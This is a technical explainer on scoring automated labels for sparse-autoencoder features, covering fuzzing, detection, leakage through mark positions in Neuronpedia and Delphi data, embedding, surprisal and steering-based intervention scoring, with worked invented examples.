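The eight contexts from the constructed example show how the later version treats a label that is too broad. Marked tokens are in bold. In the silent texts, the marks are on random tokens other than "stop".

| The feature fires | The feature is silent |
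|---|---|
| Please don't **stop** the music now | The bus stop is around the **corner** |
| They won't **stop** asking for money | She **told** him to stop shouting |
| I don't **stop** for strangers | We don't eat **meat** on Fridays |
| The rain won't **stop** until Monday | The committee **approved** the budget |

An ideal reader now judges the marked words, not the whole text.

| Label | Correct marks accepted | Wrong marks rejected | Fuzzing | Detection |
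|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the word "stop" | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| B: "stop" after "don't" | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| C: "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Detection tied label A with label B, but fuzzing ranks label A above label B and level with the correct label. The difference comes from the two silent texts that contain "stop". In detection, a reader given label A wrongly says that the feature fires somewhere in "The bus stop is around the corner". In fuzzing, the reader only has to judge whether the marked word, "corner", is "stop", and correctly says no. Label A wrongly predicts that the feature fires on "stop" in that text, but fuzzing doesn't test this because "stop" isn't marked.

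The scores would be the same if the negatives were activating texts with the wrong tokens marked, as in "Please don't stop the **music** now", because the reader would reject them under all three labels.

Label A's score falls only if a mark lands on "stop" in a silent text. Deliberately marking "stop" in the two silent texts that contain it would lower the score to 0.75, but random marks seldom land on that word. Suppose again that one 32-token text in 300 contains "stop". With one mark per negative, the mark lands on "stop" in about one negative in 9,600, so a set of 100 negatives has roughly a 1% chance of containing such a case. With several marks per text, the score is even less likely to fall, because the reader accepts a text only if every mark fits.

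Harder negatives help less in fuzzing than in detection. If every negative came from a neighbouring feature that fires on bus stops, detection would immediately reveal the flaw in label A, but a single random mark would still miss "stop" in 31 of 32 cases. For fuzzing to do the same, the marks would have to go on the token that activates the neighbour.

EleutherAI suggested two other ways to make better negatives from activating texts. One is to replace the activating tokens with synonyms that don't activate the feature, which would test labels that name a specific group of tokens. The other is to have a language model rewrite the surrounding words before the tokens are marked. For label A, rewriting could turn "don't **stop**" into "must **stop**". Someone would then have to run the subject model on the new text to confirm that the feature doesn't activate.

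Fuzzing also misses context errors in labels for real features. Paulo and colleagues note that a label can score high on fuzzing if it identifies the right tokens but not the right contexts, especially when the tokens are common. One label about linking verbs scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection.

### Whether scorers notice wrong marks

EleutherAI's scorer, Llama 3 70B, did not reject every wrong mark, as an ideal reader would. When the researchers inspected individual features, detection and fuzzing largely agreed on the activating examples, but fuzzing "utterly fails to classify mislabeled examples". They suspected that the task was too hard for the model, which worried them because the wrong marks were on random tokens and should have been easy to spot. They proposed testing more worked examples and stronger models.

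If a scorer accepts almost any marks, its balanced accuracy stays near 0.5 whether the label is good or bad. EleutherAI's choice of negatives may have contributed to this problem, because a wrong mark in an activating text is still in a text that fits the label. A scorer that judges the text as a whole, instead of checking each marked word, will tend to accept the mark.

Scorers evidently do better on the later version. Paulo and colleagues report a median balanced accuracy of 0.76, which requires a scorer to reject at least 52% of the negatives even if it accepts every positive. But some of the gain probably comes from easier negatives, and rejecting marked words in an unrelated text is weak evidence that the label identifies the feature.

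### Scoring without the label

A preprint by Chen from October 2026 raises a different problem, which is that the marks can give away the answer. Chen examined the fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 randomly chosen features of an autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small. Nearly all of the 1,001 runs are split equally between two scorers, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B. Each feature has 20 activating texts and five non-activating ones, far fewer than in Neuronpedia's general description of the method, so one wrong verdict on a non-activating text lowers balanced accuracy by 0.1.

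Chen compared the scorers' stored verdicts with two simple rules that don't use the label. The centre rule gives "yes" if the middle token of the text is marked. The count rule gives "yes" if the number of marks differs from the number in the negatives.

| Test texts | One-position rule | Count rule | Language-model scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small (500 features) | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.838 |
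| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B (12 features) | 0.552 | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Delphi, default settings (50 features) | 0.978 | 0.944 | no stored runs |
| Delphi, centred texts (50 features) | 0.994 | 0.935 | no stored runs |

The centre rule uses no information about what the feature means, but on the GPT-2 runs it did better than the language models that had read the label. It beat Gemini on 312 runs and lost on 59, and it beat Llama on 437 and lost on 23.

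The centre rule works because of how Neuronpedia's pipeline prepares the texts. It cuts each activating text to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which puts the peak on the ninth token in 91.3% of cases. The code then marks every token with at least 30% of the text's maximum activation, so the peak is always marked. In the negatives, it marks random positions but resets the random number generator to the same seed each time, so the marks fall in the same places in every negative, and almost never on the ninth token.

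The count rule works because of a mismatch in the same code. Each negative gets as many marks as the average number of active tokens in the positives, rounded up. But in the positives, the code marks only tokens above the 30% threshold and leaves out weakly active ones. Negatives therefore have 3.6 marks on average and positives 1.9, although Neuronpedia describes the proportions as the same. In the Gemma runs, the averages are 19.9 and 9.2. Those runs use 127-token texts in which the peak can be anywhere, so the centre rule gets only 0.552, but the count rule still beats the scorers on 24 of 27 runs.

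Current versions of the Delphi library also reveal the answer through the marks' positions, but in a different way. By default, Delphi doesn't centre its 32-token texts. (Its centring setting does the reverse of what its name suggests.) Its code always marks the 25th token of a negative, along with at least one other. Only 4.3% of the positives have a mark on that token, so the rule "yes, unless the 25th token is marked" reaches 0.978. If the user does centre the texts, the positives also peak on the 25th token, and this rule falls to chance. The negatives' extra mark on the last token then separates the two groups almost perfectly, at 0.994, although Chen picked that position after seeing the data.

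### Other data that give away the answer

Simulation scores have a related weakness, since much of a score can come from telling strongly activating texts from random ones, without finding the right tokens in them. Chen took 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's release, for which GPT-4 had simulated the activations. The files list each neuron's five top-activating sequences before the random ones. Predicting activity on every token of the first five sequences, and none elsewhere, gives an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, against 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 did not see this order.

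Chen recommends publishing every score next to the score of the best label-free rule on the same items. In Chen's view, a score is evidence about a label only if it beats the rule's score and drops to that level or below when the scorer gets a shuffled label from another feature.

### A bound and a repair

Chen also works out how well any rule that looks only at the marks can do. Let $S$ be whatever the rule takes into account, such as the positions of the marks or their number. Let $P_+$ and $P_-$ be the distributions of $S$ among positives and negatives, and let $g(S)$ be the probability that the rule answers "yes". Then

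$$\mathrm{BA}(g) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \mathbb{E}_+[g(S)] - \mathbb{E}_-[g(S)]\big) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)\big)$$

where BA is balanced accuracy and TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of $|P_+(S) - P_-(S)|$ over all values of $S$. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The inequality holds because a rule gains from a "yes" only on values of $S$ that are more common among positives, and adding up all those gains gives exactly the total variation. The best possible rule answers "yes" on those values and "no" on the rest.

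In Delphi's default texts, for example, the 25th token is marked in 4.3% of positives and 100% of negatives. If $S$ records only whether that token is marked, the total variation is 0.957, so the bound is 0.978. The simple rule of calling a text negative when its 25th token is marked reaches this bound.

If the marks have the same distribution in positives and negatives, the total variation is 0 and every such rule scores exactly 0.5. Chen therefore proposes giving each negative the mark positions of a randomly chosen positive of the same feature and length, whatever the text. If the pipeline used each positive's marks exactly once, for an equal number of negatives, the marks alone would carry no information about whether a text is positive or negative. Chen did not build or score such texts.

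The repair corrects only the positions and number of marks. A scorer could still compare the marked words without using the label. It receives five texts at a time. If "stop" is marked in three of them, and "corner" and "meat" in the other two, it can infer which texts belong together. Testing the same items with shuffled labels would reveal this. The repair also doesn't help with label A, because a mark copied onto a random text would rarely land on "stop".

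### Do scorers use the cues?

The rules' high scores show that the answer can be worked out from the marks, but not that the language models do this. The models scored well below the centre rule, so if they used the cue, they used it badly. A scorer that relied only on the marks would also give random labels high scores, but random labels scored near chance in the experiments of Paulo and colleagues. However, their test texts may not have contained the same cues.

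The evidence for the centre rule is incomplete because Neuronpedia stores each run's texts, activations and verdicts but not the marks. Chen rebuilt the marks from the code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. A wrong guess would affect only the positions of the marks in the negatives. When Chen assumed that these were uniformly random, the centre rule's score fell from 0.979 to 0.880, because 3.6 marks among 17 tokens hit the middle one about a fifth of the time. That is still above the scorers' average of 0.838, but the rule beat the scorers on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could be chance. The count rule doesn't depend on the positions, so its score of 0.969 is more reliable.

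Few items can show whether a scorer follows the centre cue, because the cue and the correct answer almost always agree. Among the first 50 features, the cue and the correct answer disagreed on 16 items for each of three scorers. Eleven were positives with no mark in the centre, and the scorers accepted nine, nine and ten of them, a rate at least as high as for the other positives. The other five were negatives with a mark in the centre, and all three scorers rejected them all. These results show no sign that the scorers used the centre cue, but 16 items are too few to rule it out.

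The evidence on the count cue is less clear. Features on which the count rule did well also tended to get higher accuracy from the language models, with Spearman correlations of about 0.3. The language models may have been responding to the number of marks, or features that fire sharply on a few tokens may be easier for both the models and the count rule. A model that followed the instructions could also produce this correlation, since a text with more marks has more chances to contain a wrong one.

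A leak could inflate all scores equally and leave the ranking of features intact. Chen ran a preregistered test of whether the ranking changes, using simulation scores instead of fuzzing scores. The only scorer was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers. Jev scored 49 features twice, once on Neuronpedia's cropped texts and once on 64-token passages of web text in which the peak fell at a random position.

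If the cropping determined the ranking of the features, Jev's scores on the cropped texts should correlate more strongly with the scores of a blind guess that only the centre token is active than with Jev's own scores on the clean passages. The Spearman correlation was 0.512 with the blind guess and 0.732 with the clean passages. Chen concluded that the cropping does influence the scores, but that the test did not show it reordering the features.

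Chen does not treat this as proof that the rankings are safe. When Chen ran the test on artificial scores that mixed the two influences, it detected no harm until cropping made up 60% of the mixture, so it could easily miss a moderate distortion. The test also covers only one autoencoder and doesn't examine the fuzzing rankings themselves. Those rankings have other problems, since *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found fuzzing scores unreliable even when only the wording of a label changed.

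Jev's average score fell from 0.478 on the cropped texts to 0.331 on the clean passages, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower. The clean passages are also longer and contain a larger share of random text, so the cropping may not account for the whole drop. On the clean passages, Jev still scored far above the 0.013 it got with shuffled labels, so it was using the labels there.

Chen also checked whether cropping changes which of several labels for the same feature scores highest. Jev scored 105 labels for the 49 features, and the same label scored highest on both sets of texts for 36 features. But splitting a single set in half produced about as much disagreement as comparing the two sets, so ten passages per feature were too few to tell whether cropping mattered.

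Cropping did the clearest damage when Chen trained a new scorer on the cropped texts. A small model, trained on 360 features to predict which tokens activate a feature given its label, reached a correlation of 0.526 on 100 unseen features. Without labels, the same model reached 0.438, or 83% of that score. On the clean passages, the version trained with labels fell to 0.193. It did use the labels, since shuffling them left it with only 31% of its score on the cropped texts, but much of what it had learned was where Neuronpedia cuts its texts.

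## Embedding and surprisal scoring: measuring the fit without asking for a verdict

Paulo and colleagues also propose two protocols that, unlike detection and fuzzing, don't ask a language model for a yes-or-no answer. Embedding scoring measures how close a label is to a text in the vector space of a small encoder. Surprisal scoring measures how much a label helps a language model predict a text. Both produce a number for each text, and the label's score is the AUROC of those numbers.

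### Labels as search queries

An encoder is a network that turns a whole text into one vector, called a sentence embedding. It is trained to give texts with related meanings nearby vectors, so a search engine can embed a query and return the documents whose vectors are nearest. Paulo and colleagues treat the label as the query and the contexts as the documents. A good label should retrieve the contexts on which the feature fires.

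The encoder embeds the activating contexts and a random set of non-activating ones. It then embeds the label behind a short instruction, "Retrieve sentences that could be related to the interpretation", where "interpretation" means the label. With $q$ for the label's vector and $d$ for a context's vector, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$$

which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The label's score is the AUROC of these similarities.

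Paulo and colleagues picked Stella-400M as the encoder because it is small (400 million parameters) and does well on MTEB, a standard benchmark for embedding models. An encoder with 7 billion parameters gave similar scores, though they think the approach needs more investigation.

Embedding scoring takes about 4,000 tokens to score 100 contexts, less than a quarter of what detection needs. At $0.13 per million tokens, it costs about $50 for 100,000 features, compared with $588 for detection with Llama 70B.

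The saving could be larger still, because a context's vector doesn't depend on the label. A researcher could embed 10,000 random 32-token texts once, for about four cents, and compare them with every label in the autoencoder. A language-model scorer would have to read all of them again for each label. Embedding scoring can therefore use large samples of random text that would be too expensive for detection, although they only help if the encoder can distinguish texts that match a label from texts that nearly match it.

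### An AUROC by hand

The eight contexts from the constructed example show how the score works. The similarities to label C ("stop" after "don't" or "won't") are invented.

| The feature fires | Similarity | The feature is silent | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please don't stop the music now | 0.60 | The bus stop is around the corner | 0.48 |
| They won't stop asking for money | 0.50 | She told him to stop shouting | 0.58 |
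| I don't stop for strangers | 0.45 | We don't eat meat on Fridays | 0.40 |
| The rain won't stop until Monday | 0.55 | The committee approved the budget | 0.10 |

Pairing each of the four activating texts with each of the four silent texts gives 16 pairs. The text about music outranks all four silent texts. The texts about money and rain outrank three each, and the text about strangers outranks two. So 12 of the 16 pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 0.75.

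An ideal reader with the same label gets 1.0 on detection. All four pairs in the wrong order include a silent text that contains "stop", and three of them include "She told him to stop shouting". If random texts with a similarity of about 0.10 replaced the two silent "stop" texts, label C would score 1.0 here too, and labels A and B might well also.

### What the encoder loses

A single vector has to represent all 32 tokens. It best preserves the subject of the text, because most of the words share it and search depends on it. It tends to lose details that depend on one word or on how the words fit together.

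Embedding scoring does not mark the token on which the feature fires, so it cannot penalise label D, which places the activation on "don't" instead of "stop". Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, call low sensitivity to the activating token the main weakness of embedding scoring.

Embedding scoring also handles grammatical role poorly, for a similar reason. A label such as "prepositions that follow a verb of motion" can apply to text on any subject, so the activating texts have no common subject for the encoder to detect. Negation is probably a problem too. "Don't stop the music" and "stop the music" have the same subject and nearly the same words, so an encoder is likely to place them close together. Paulo and colleagues did not test negation separately, so this is an inference from how encoders work.

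Embedding scoring should therefore underrate correct labels for features that respond to function words, punctuation or syntax. Examples include the apostrophe features that Cunningham and colleagues found and a feature for connectives such as "plus", whose label scored only 0.43 on embedding despite doing well on simulation. For the same reason, embedding scoring favours labels that name a subject. If a feature fires only on the word "leftovers", the label "texts about food" can still lie close to every activating text in embedding space.

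### Scores for real labels

Paulo and colleagues report embedding scores for labels that different explainers wrote for the 131,000-feature autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B.

| Labels | Median | Middle half of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.51 | 0.44 to 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.54 to 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.67 | 0.57 to 0.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.70 | 0.58 to 0.81 |
| Human | 0.71 | 0.62 to 0.81 |

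The untrained autoencoder has no embedding score, and the human labels cover only 100 features. On detection, the medians for the human, Claude and Llama 70B labels are within 0.01 of each other, but on embedding scoring the human labels are 0.04 above Llama's. The human labels may be better in a way that detection misses, or their wording may suit the encoder.

The medians are lower than those for detection, and using AUROC instead of balanced accuracy doesn't explain the gap. The two measures are equal for yes-or-no verdicts. For graded similarities, AUROC is at least as high as the balanced accuracy at any cutoff, provided that a higher similarity always makes it more likely that the feature fires. An embedding score of 0.67 therefore reflects a weaker classifier than a detection score of 0.74.

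Embedding scoring also favours a different way of writing labels than fuzzing and detection do. The median embedding score was 0.70 when the explainer saw only the strongest activations, 0.68 when it saw examples from all ten deciles and 0.66 when it saw a random sample. Fuzzing and detection scores were 0.73 and 0.72 for the strongest activations, and 0.77 and 0.74 for the deciles. One likely reason is that the strongest activations produce more concise and specific labels, which lie closer to the texts they describe, and the encoder can't easily pick up the weaker activations that such labels miss. The differences are small compared with the spread within each group, but a researcher who tuned the explainer on embedding scores alone would choose the sampling method that does worst on fuzzing and detection.

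Paulo and colleagues suggest using embedding scores to iterate quickly on labels, or to separate features with bad labels from those with good ones. In the table, a cutoff at 0.57 would remove about three quarters of the random labels and a quarter of Llama 70B's. Some of that quarter will be bad labels, but others will be good labels for features that the encoder doesn't capture. Running detection or fuzzing on low-scoring labels is therefore better than discarding them.

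### Training the encoder to read the marks

The most direct later test of embedding scoring drops the label. In the example embedding scoring of Paulo and Belrose, the query is another text on which the feature fires. For a query $q^+$, a set $E^+$ of $N$ activating texts and a set $E^-$ of $N$ non-activating texts, they compute

$$\Delta_+ = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{e \in E^+} \cos(q^+, e) - \sum_{e \in E^-} \cos(q^+, e)\Big)$$

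The gap is how much closer an activating query lies to its own group than to the other. The same gap is computed for a non-activating query, with the groups exchanged, and the two gaps are used to derive an AUROC. The score measures whether a feature's texts cluster together, so it can't be used to choose between two labels. But it uses the same kind of encoder, and angle brackets mark the active tokens in the texts, so it shows whether an encoder can use those marks.

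Scores from an off-the-shelf encoder agreed only moderately with human results. Paulo and Belrose compared the scores with a test in which a person sees five texts and has to find the one on which the feature doesn't fire. For 56 features of autoencoders trained on a small language model, SmolLM2 135M, the embedding scores had a correlation of 0.48 with human accuracy. When a language model took the same test, the correlation was 0.84. Paulo and Belrose suspected that the encoder did worse because it had only 22 million parameters and didn't understand the brackets.

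The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (2026), points to the brackets. There, Paulo and Belrose used a Stella encoder with 400 million parameters. Without further training it did no better than the small one, with a correlation of 0.42 on 112 features. They then trained it on about 300 features of a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input. Each feature supplied 100 sets of texts, and the training raised the similarity between a query and the activating texts relative to everything else in the batch. The correlation with human accuracy rose to 0.78, slightly above the language model's 0.75 in the same data. (The paper's conclusion still says that embedding does worse than the language model, which was true of the earlier version.)

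Training raised the encoder's correlation with fuzzing from 0.50 to 0.87 and lowered its correlation with detection from 0.60 to 0.52. These changes would be expected if the encoder had learned to attend to the marked tokens instead of the text as a whole. The result also held for features from other models. On 50 Gemma 2 9B features, the correlation with fuzzing was 0.90. But all the training features had scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection, so the training may have favoured the kind of feature that fuzzing rates highly.

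An encoder trained on marked texts could learn patterns in the marks instead of what the marked words mean. Chen found that the marks alone are almost enough to predict the answer in Delphi's fuzzing data. The close match with human accuracy makes a large effect less likely but doesn't rule it out.

These results suggest that the encoder's training limits embedding scoring more than its size does, consistent with the finding that a 7-billion-parameter encoder brought no improvement. They don't show that the trained encoder would score labels better, because it was trained to compare texts with other texts, and a label is a description with no marks in it.

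### Little use so far

Few later studies score labels by embedding. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), a follow-up that uses Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, reports detection and fuzzing scores. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) names OpenAI's simulation scoring and Delphi's detection scoring as the two systems that dominate current practice.

The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) lists four studies that use cosine similarity, including that of Paulo and colleagues, but it doesn't distinguish between comparing a label with texts and comparing two labels with each other. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* compared the embeddings of labels that different pipeline settings produced for the same feature, and found that they stayed close together even when the labels' scores varied a lot. A label's similarity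 to a high-scoring label is therefore weak evidence that it would score well itself. The study didn't test the reliability of embedding scoring or surprisal scoring.

### Surprisal scoring

Surprisal scoring replaces the encoder with a base model, a language model trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Paulo and colleagues use Llama 3.1 70B. If a label describes a text, the model should predict the text better when given the label. Surprisal scoring measures this with the loss, the average negative log probability that the model assigns to each token.

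Some texts are easier to predict than others whatever the label, so the loss alone would mostly reflect how ordinary the text is. Paulo and colleagues therefore compute it twice, with the real label $z$ and with a fixed placeholder $\tilde{z}$, "Various unrelated sentences". The label's information value for a text $x$ is

$$V(x, z) = \log p_M(x \mid z) - \log p_M(x \mid \tilde{z})$$

where $p_M$ is the probability that the base model assigns to the text. For texts of equal length, ranking them by $V$ is the same as ranking them by how much the label lowers the loss. The label's score is the AUROC of $V$, so a good label has to help more on activating texts than on the others.

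The base model can't follow instructions, so the prompt imitates a document that lists descriptions of text features, each followed by sentences that fit. The worked examples include a description of sentences with a four-digit year and one of text about banks. The label is the next description, and the text to be scored follows it.

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so $V$ is a sum of one gain or loss per token. Suppose the model gives "stop" a probability of 0.02 after "They won't" with the placeholder and 0.40 with label C. That token adds $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ to $V$. In "She told him to stop shouting", the label might raise the probability of "stop" only from 0.01 to 0.04, which adds 1.4. In "The committee approved the budget", the label raises the probability of words that don't appear, so $V$ is probably negative. With these invented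 numbers, surprisal scoring ranks the texts correctly, including the one the encoder scored wrongly. This is possible because the model processes the words in order and can use the "won't" before "stop".

Surprisal scores and embedding scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.79, and both agreed only weakly with human ratings. This may be partly because surprisal scoring sums over tokens. A label about banking makes many words in a text about banks slightly more likely, and these gains add up. A label about the word "plus" helps predict only one token in 32, and small random changes on the other 31 can hide that gain. Surprisal scoring would then favor labels that name a subject, as embedding scoring does for a different reason.

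Paulo and colleagues say that surprisal should capture both the relevance of the context and the specific token, but that their setup needs improvement. They report no median scores or cost for it. Scoring a new label takes one pass of a 70-billion-parameter model over each text, while the loss under the placeholder can be stored and reused. The method needs no output tokens, but like all-at-once simulation it needs the model's probabilities for its prompt tokens, so it can't be used with the leading closed models.

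The survey by Feldhus and Kopf lists no other study that uses surprisal scoring. It also groups the method with output-based evaluations, alongside steering, but surprisal scoring doesn't use the subject model's output. Like detection, it tests a label against the texts on which a feature fires.

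## Intervention scoring: does steering on the feature produce what the label predicts

The protocols so far test a label against texts on which a feature fires. Intervention scoring, which Paulo and colleagues also propose, tests it against text that the subject model writes under steering, with the feature's activation artificially raised. If the label describes the feature's effect, it should fit the steered text better than text written without steering.

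### Why describe effects

Some features have an obvious effect on a model's output but no simple pattern in their inputs. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, from the autoencoder with 131,000 features. Activating it makes the model output words associated with reputation. It fires in texts where the next word is likely to relate to reputation, which could include "After the scandal, the company tried to restore its" and "For years the restaurant has enjoyed an excellent" (both invented). These texts have no distinctive word or subject in common. The feature's detection score is only 0.6, and a quarter of random labels score above 0.58.

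EleutherAI had already run into this problem in a Pythia model, with a feature that fired on function words and punctuation marks. Llama 3 70B, acting as the explainer, could find no pattern in the words before them. It produced a sensible label only when it was also shown the tokens that the feature most directly promotes, which included "her", "she" and "herself". The correct label was that the feature promotes gendered pronouns. To test that label on existing texts, a scorer would have to predict whether Pythia was about to produce a gendered pronoun at each point.

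Paulo and colleagues call such a unit an output feature, which they define as one that causes a property of the model's output that is easy to explain in natural language. They give two reasons for labelling it by its effects. First, the effects may be much simpler than the triggers. To describe the triggers, an explainer has to approximate everything the subject model computed before that layer, which gets harder as subject models become more capable. Second, people want to use labels for steering, and a label that predicts when a feature fires may not predict how it affects the output. Huang, Geiger and colleagues had already found this problem with labels for neurons.

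*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives examples of Gemma 2 features whose steering effects differ from what activates them. One feature fires strongly on the word "primary". Low and medium steering had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature is associated with forms of the word "contact", but steering on it made the model write about "lenses".

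The "stop" feature from the constructed example might behave in the same way. Steering on it could produce words that often follow "don't stop", such as "believing" or "until". Label C, "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'", would then get a low intervention score because it doesn't describe the feature's effect, even though it describes the triggers perfectly.

### The score

For a label $z$ and an intervention $I$ on the feature, the score is

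$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i \sim G_I(x)}[\log p_M(z \mid i)] - \mathbb{E}_{g \sim G(x)}[\log p_M(z \mid g)]\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $G_I(x)$ is the distribution of texts the subject model generates from it with steering, and $G(x)$ is the distribution without steering. The scorer assigns probability $p_M(z \mid i)$ to the label $z$ after reading text $i$. The score is the average increase in the label's log probability when the scorer reads steered text instead of unsteered text.

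In practice, Paulo and colleagues sample one steered and one unsteered text per prompt. The following example uses two prompts and invented log probabilities.

| Prompt | After steered text | After unsteered text | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -9.0 | -11.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | -8.0 | -9.5 | 1.5 |

The score is the average gain, 1.75 nats (natural-log units). Steering therefore multiplies the label's probability by a geometric mean of $e^{1.75} \approx 5.8$ over the two prompts.

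Surprisal scoring measures how much a label helps a model predict a text, while intervention scoring measures how much a text helps a model predict the label.

A score of 0 means steering makes the label no more likely, and a negative score means it makes the label less likely. The maximum score depends on the label, unlike balanced accuracy, where it is always 1.0. A log probability can't exceed 0, so the most a label can gain is the distance from its unsteered average to 0, which is 10.25 nats in the example. A label that is already likely after ordinary text can gain less. This should count against vague labels, because a label such as "common words" fits the unsteered text about as well as the steered text.

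The score also depends on how the label is worded, since the scorer assigns a probability to those exact words. "Reputation" and "how the public sees a person or company" might describe the feature in layer 32 equally well, but the first would probably score higher because it repeats a word that likely occurs in the steered text. This matters when comparing labels from different explainers, which may produce labels in different styles.

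A single feature's score is also fairly noisy. For instance, if the gains on 30 prompts have a standard deviation of 2 nats, the standard error of their average is about 0.37 nats, so a difference of 0.3 nats between two features would be weak evidence of which one has the better label.

### Fixing the strength of steering

Steering harder would easily inflate the score. Arad and colleagues steered on a feature for "hair" while the model continued "She saw a". At a suitable strength, the model wrote a fairly coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. At a high strength, it wrote "hair" over and over. Any scorer could label the second text, but it shows little about what the feature normally does. The "primary" feature also produced easily labeled text, repeating "school", once the steering was strong enough. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions only at a fixed strength.

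Adding the same constant to every feature's activation wouldn't make the interventions equally strong. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* that the same constant can have drastically different effects on different tokens and prompts. They instead set the feature to a multiple of the largest activation in the vector. Because the right multiple varies between methods and models, they compare interventions by how far each one moves the model's internal vector, relative to that vector's size. Two interventions that move it equally far can still change the output by different amounts.

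Paulo and colleagues measure the change at the output instead, with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering:

$$\sigma(I; \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\Big[D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_I(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big], \qquad D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the distribution of prompts, $p$ gives the subject model's ordinary probabilities, $p_I$ gives its probabilities under steering, and $t$ ranges over all possible next tokens. The divergence is 0 if steering changes nothing, and it grows as steering takes probability away from the tokens the model would normally produce.

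The table shows this for a model with only three possible next tokens and invented probabilities.

| Next token | No steering | Moderate steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| "a" | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| "reputation" | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.45 | 1.85 |

Fixing the divergence means that steering changes the output by roughly the same amount for every feature. If steering moves a share $m$ of the probability to words that were previously very unlikely, and reduces all the others in proportion, the divergence is approximately $-\ln(1-m)$, whatever the words are. At 1 nat, $m$ is about 63%. The steered text will be easy to label if that 63% goes to words about reputation, but not if it is scattered over unrelated words. Since the change is about the same size in both cases, the score can reflect how easy the change is to describe.

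A binary search finds the amount to add to each feature's activation to reach a target divergence. As an invented example, suppose the target is 1 nat. If adding 100 gives a divergence of 0.3 and adding 200 gives 1.9, the search tries 150 next. If that gives 0.97, the search stops, because Paulo and colleagues accept anything within 10% of the target. Adding more occasionally lowers the divergence, so the search sometimes misses the target by more than 10%.

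The control is only approximate even when the search succeeds. The divergence is averaged over prompts, so steering may overwhelm the model on some and barely affect it on others. The formula also covers only the next token, but steering continues while the model writes several more, and each altered token changes the context for later ones.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) keep this control in their own steering test in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, and note that it is hard to find a steering level that is effective without being destructive. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the same test in *SAEExplainer* to evaluate labels for features of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

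### From prompts to a score

Paulo and colleagues use features that fire on at least 200 of 10 million tokens of web text. For each one:

1. They sample 40 texts of 64 tokens on which the feature fires. They sort the texts by the feature's peak activation, divide them into fifths and take eight from each. They then cut each text off at the first token on which the feature fires.
2. They set aside ten of these prompts for the explainer and keep 30 for scoring.
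3. The binary search sets the strength of the steering on the 30 scoring prompts.
4. The explainer, Llama 3.1 8B, writes a label from the effect of steering on the ten other prompts.
5. The subject model continues each scoring prompt for up to eight tokens, once with steering and once without. Steering starts at the last token of the prompt and continues on every token after it.
6. The scorer, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, computes the probability of the label after each text.

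For each prompt, the explainer in step 4 receives the tokens whose probability increased most and the size of each increase, but no generated text. In one worked example in its instructions, the prompt "For some reason" comes with an increase of 0.14 for "one" and 0.01 for "1". After "Given 4x is less than 10,", the largest increases are for "4" and "10", and the correct label for the example is "numbers". Paulo and colleagues chose this format because it keeps the explainer's prompt short and precise.

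The scorer reads a passage followed by "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and the label completes the sentence. Four worked examples come first, with the labels "Asia", "numbers", "she/her pronouns" and "fruits and vegetables". These examples probably lead the scorer to expect short labels that name a topic or a kind of word. Paulo and colleagues use a base model as the scorer because its probabilities are better calibrated, which matters because the score consists entirely of probabilities.

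Step 1 cuts each prompt so that the feature is inactive until the last token, where it would naturally start to act. If the "reputation" feature fires after "the company tried to restore its", the model is likely to write "reputation" even without steering. The steered and unsteered texts then both fit the label, and the gain is small. Because the score measures the effect of additional activation, it may understate the effect of an output feature that already affects the output on these prompts.

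For a separate experiment, Paulo and colleagues removed the feature's contribution by clamping its activation to zero. This needs some care because an autoencoder's copy of the model's internal vector is never perfect, and using the copy would change the output even if nobody touched the feature. So they first compute the copying error $x - \hat{x}$ and add it back after the clamping. With $a$ for the feature's activation and $f$ for its decoder direction, the subject model continues with

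$$(\hat{x} - af) + (x - \hat{x}) = x - af$$

so the only change is the loss of the feature's own contribution. Clamping to zero tests what the feature does at its natural strength, while adding to the activation tests what it does when someone pushes it further.

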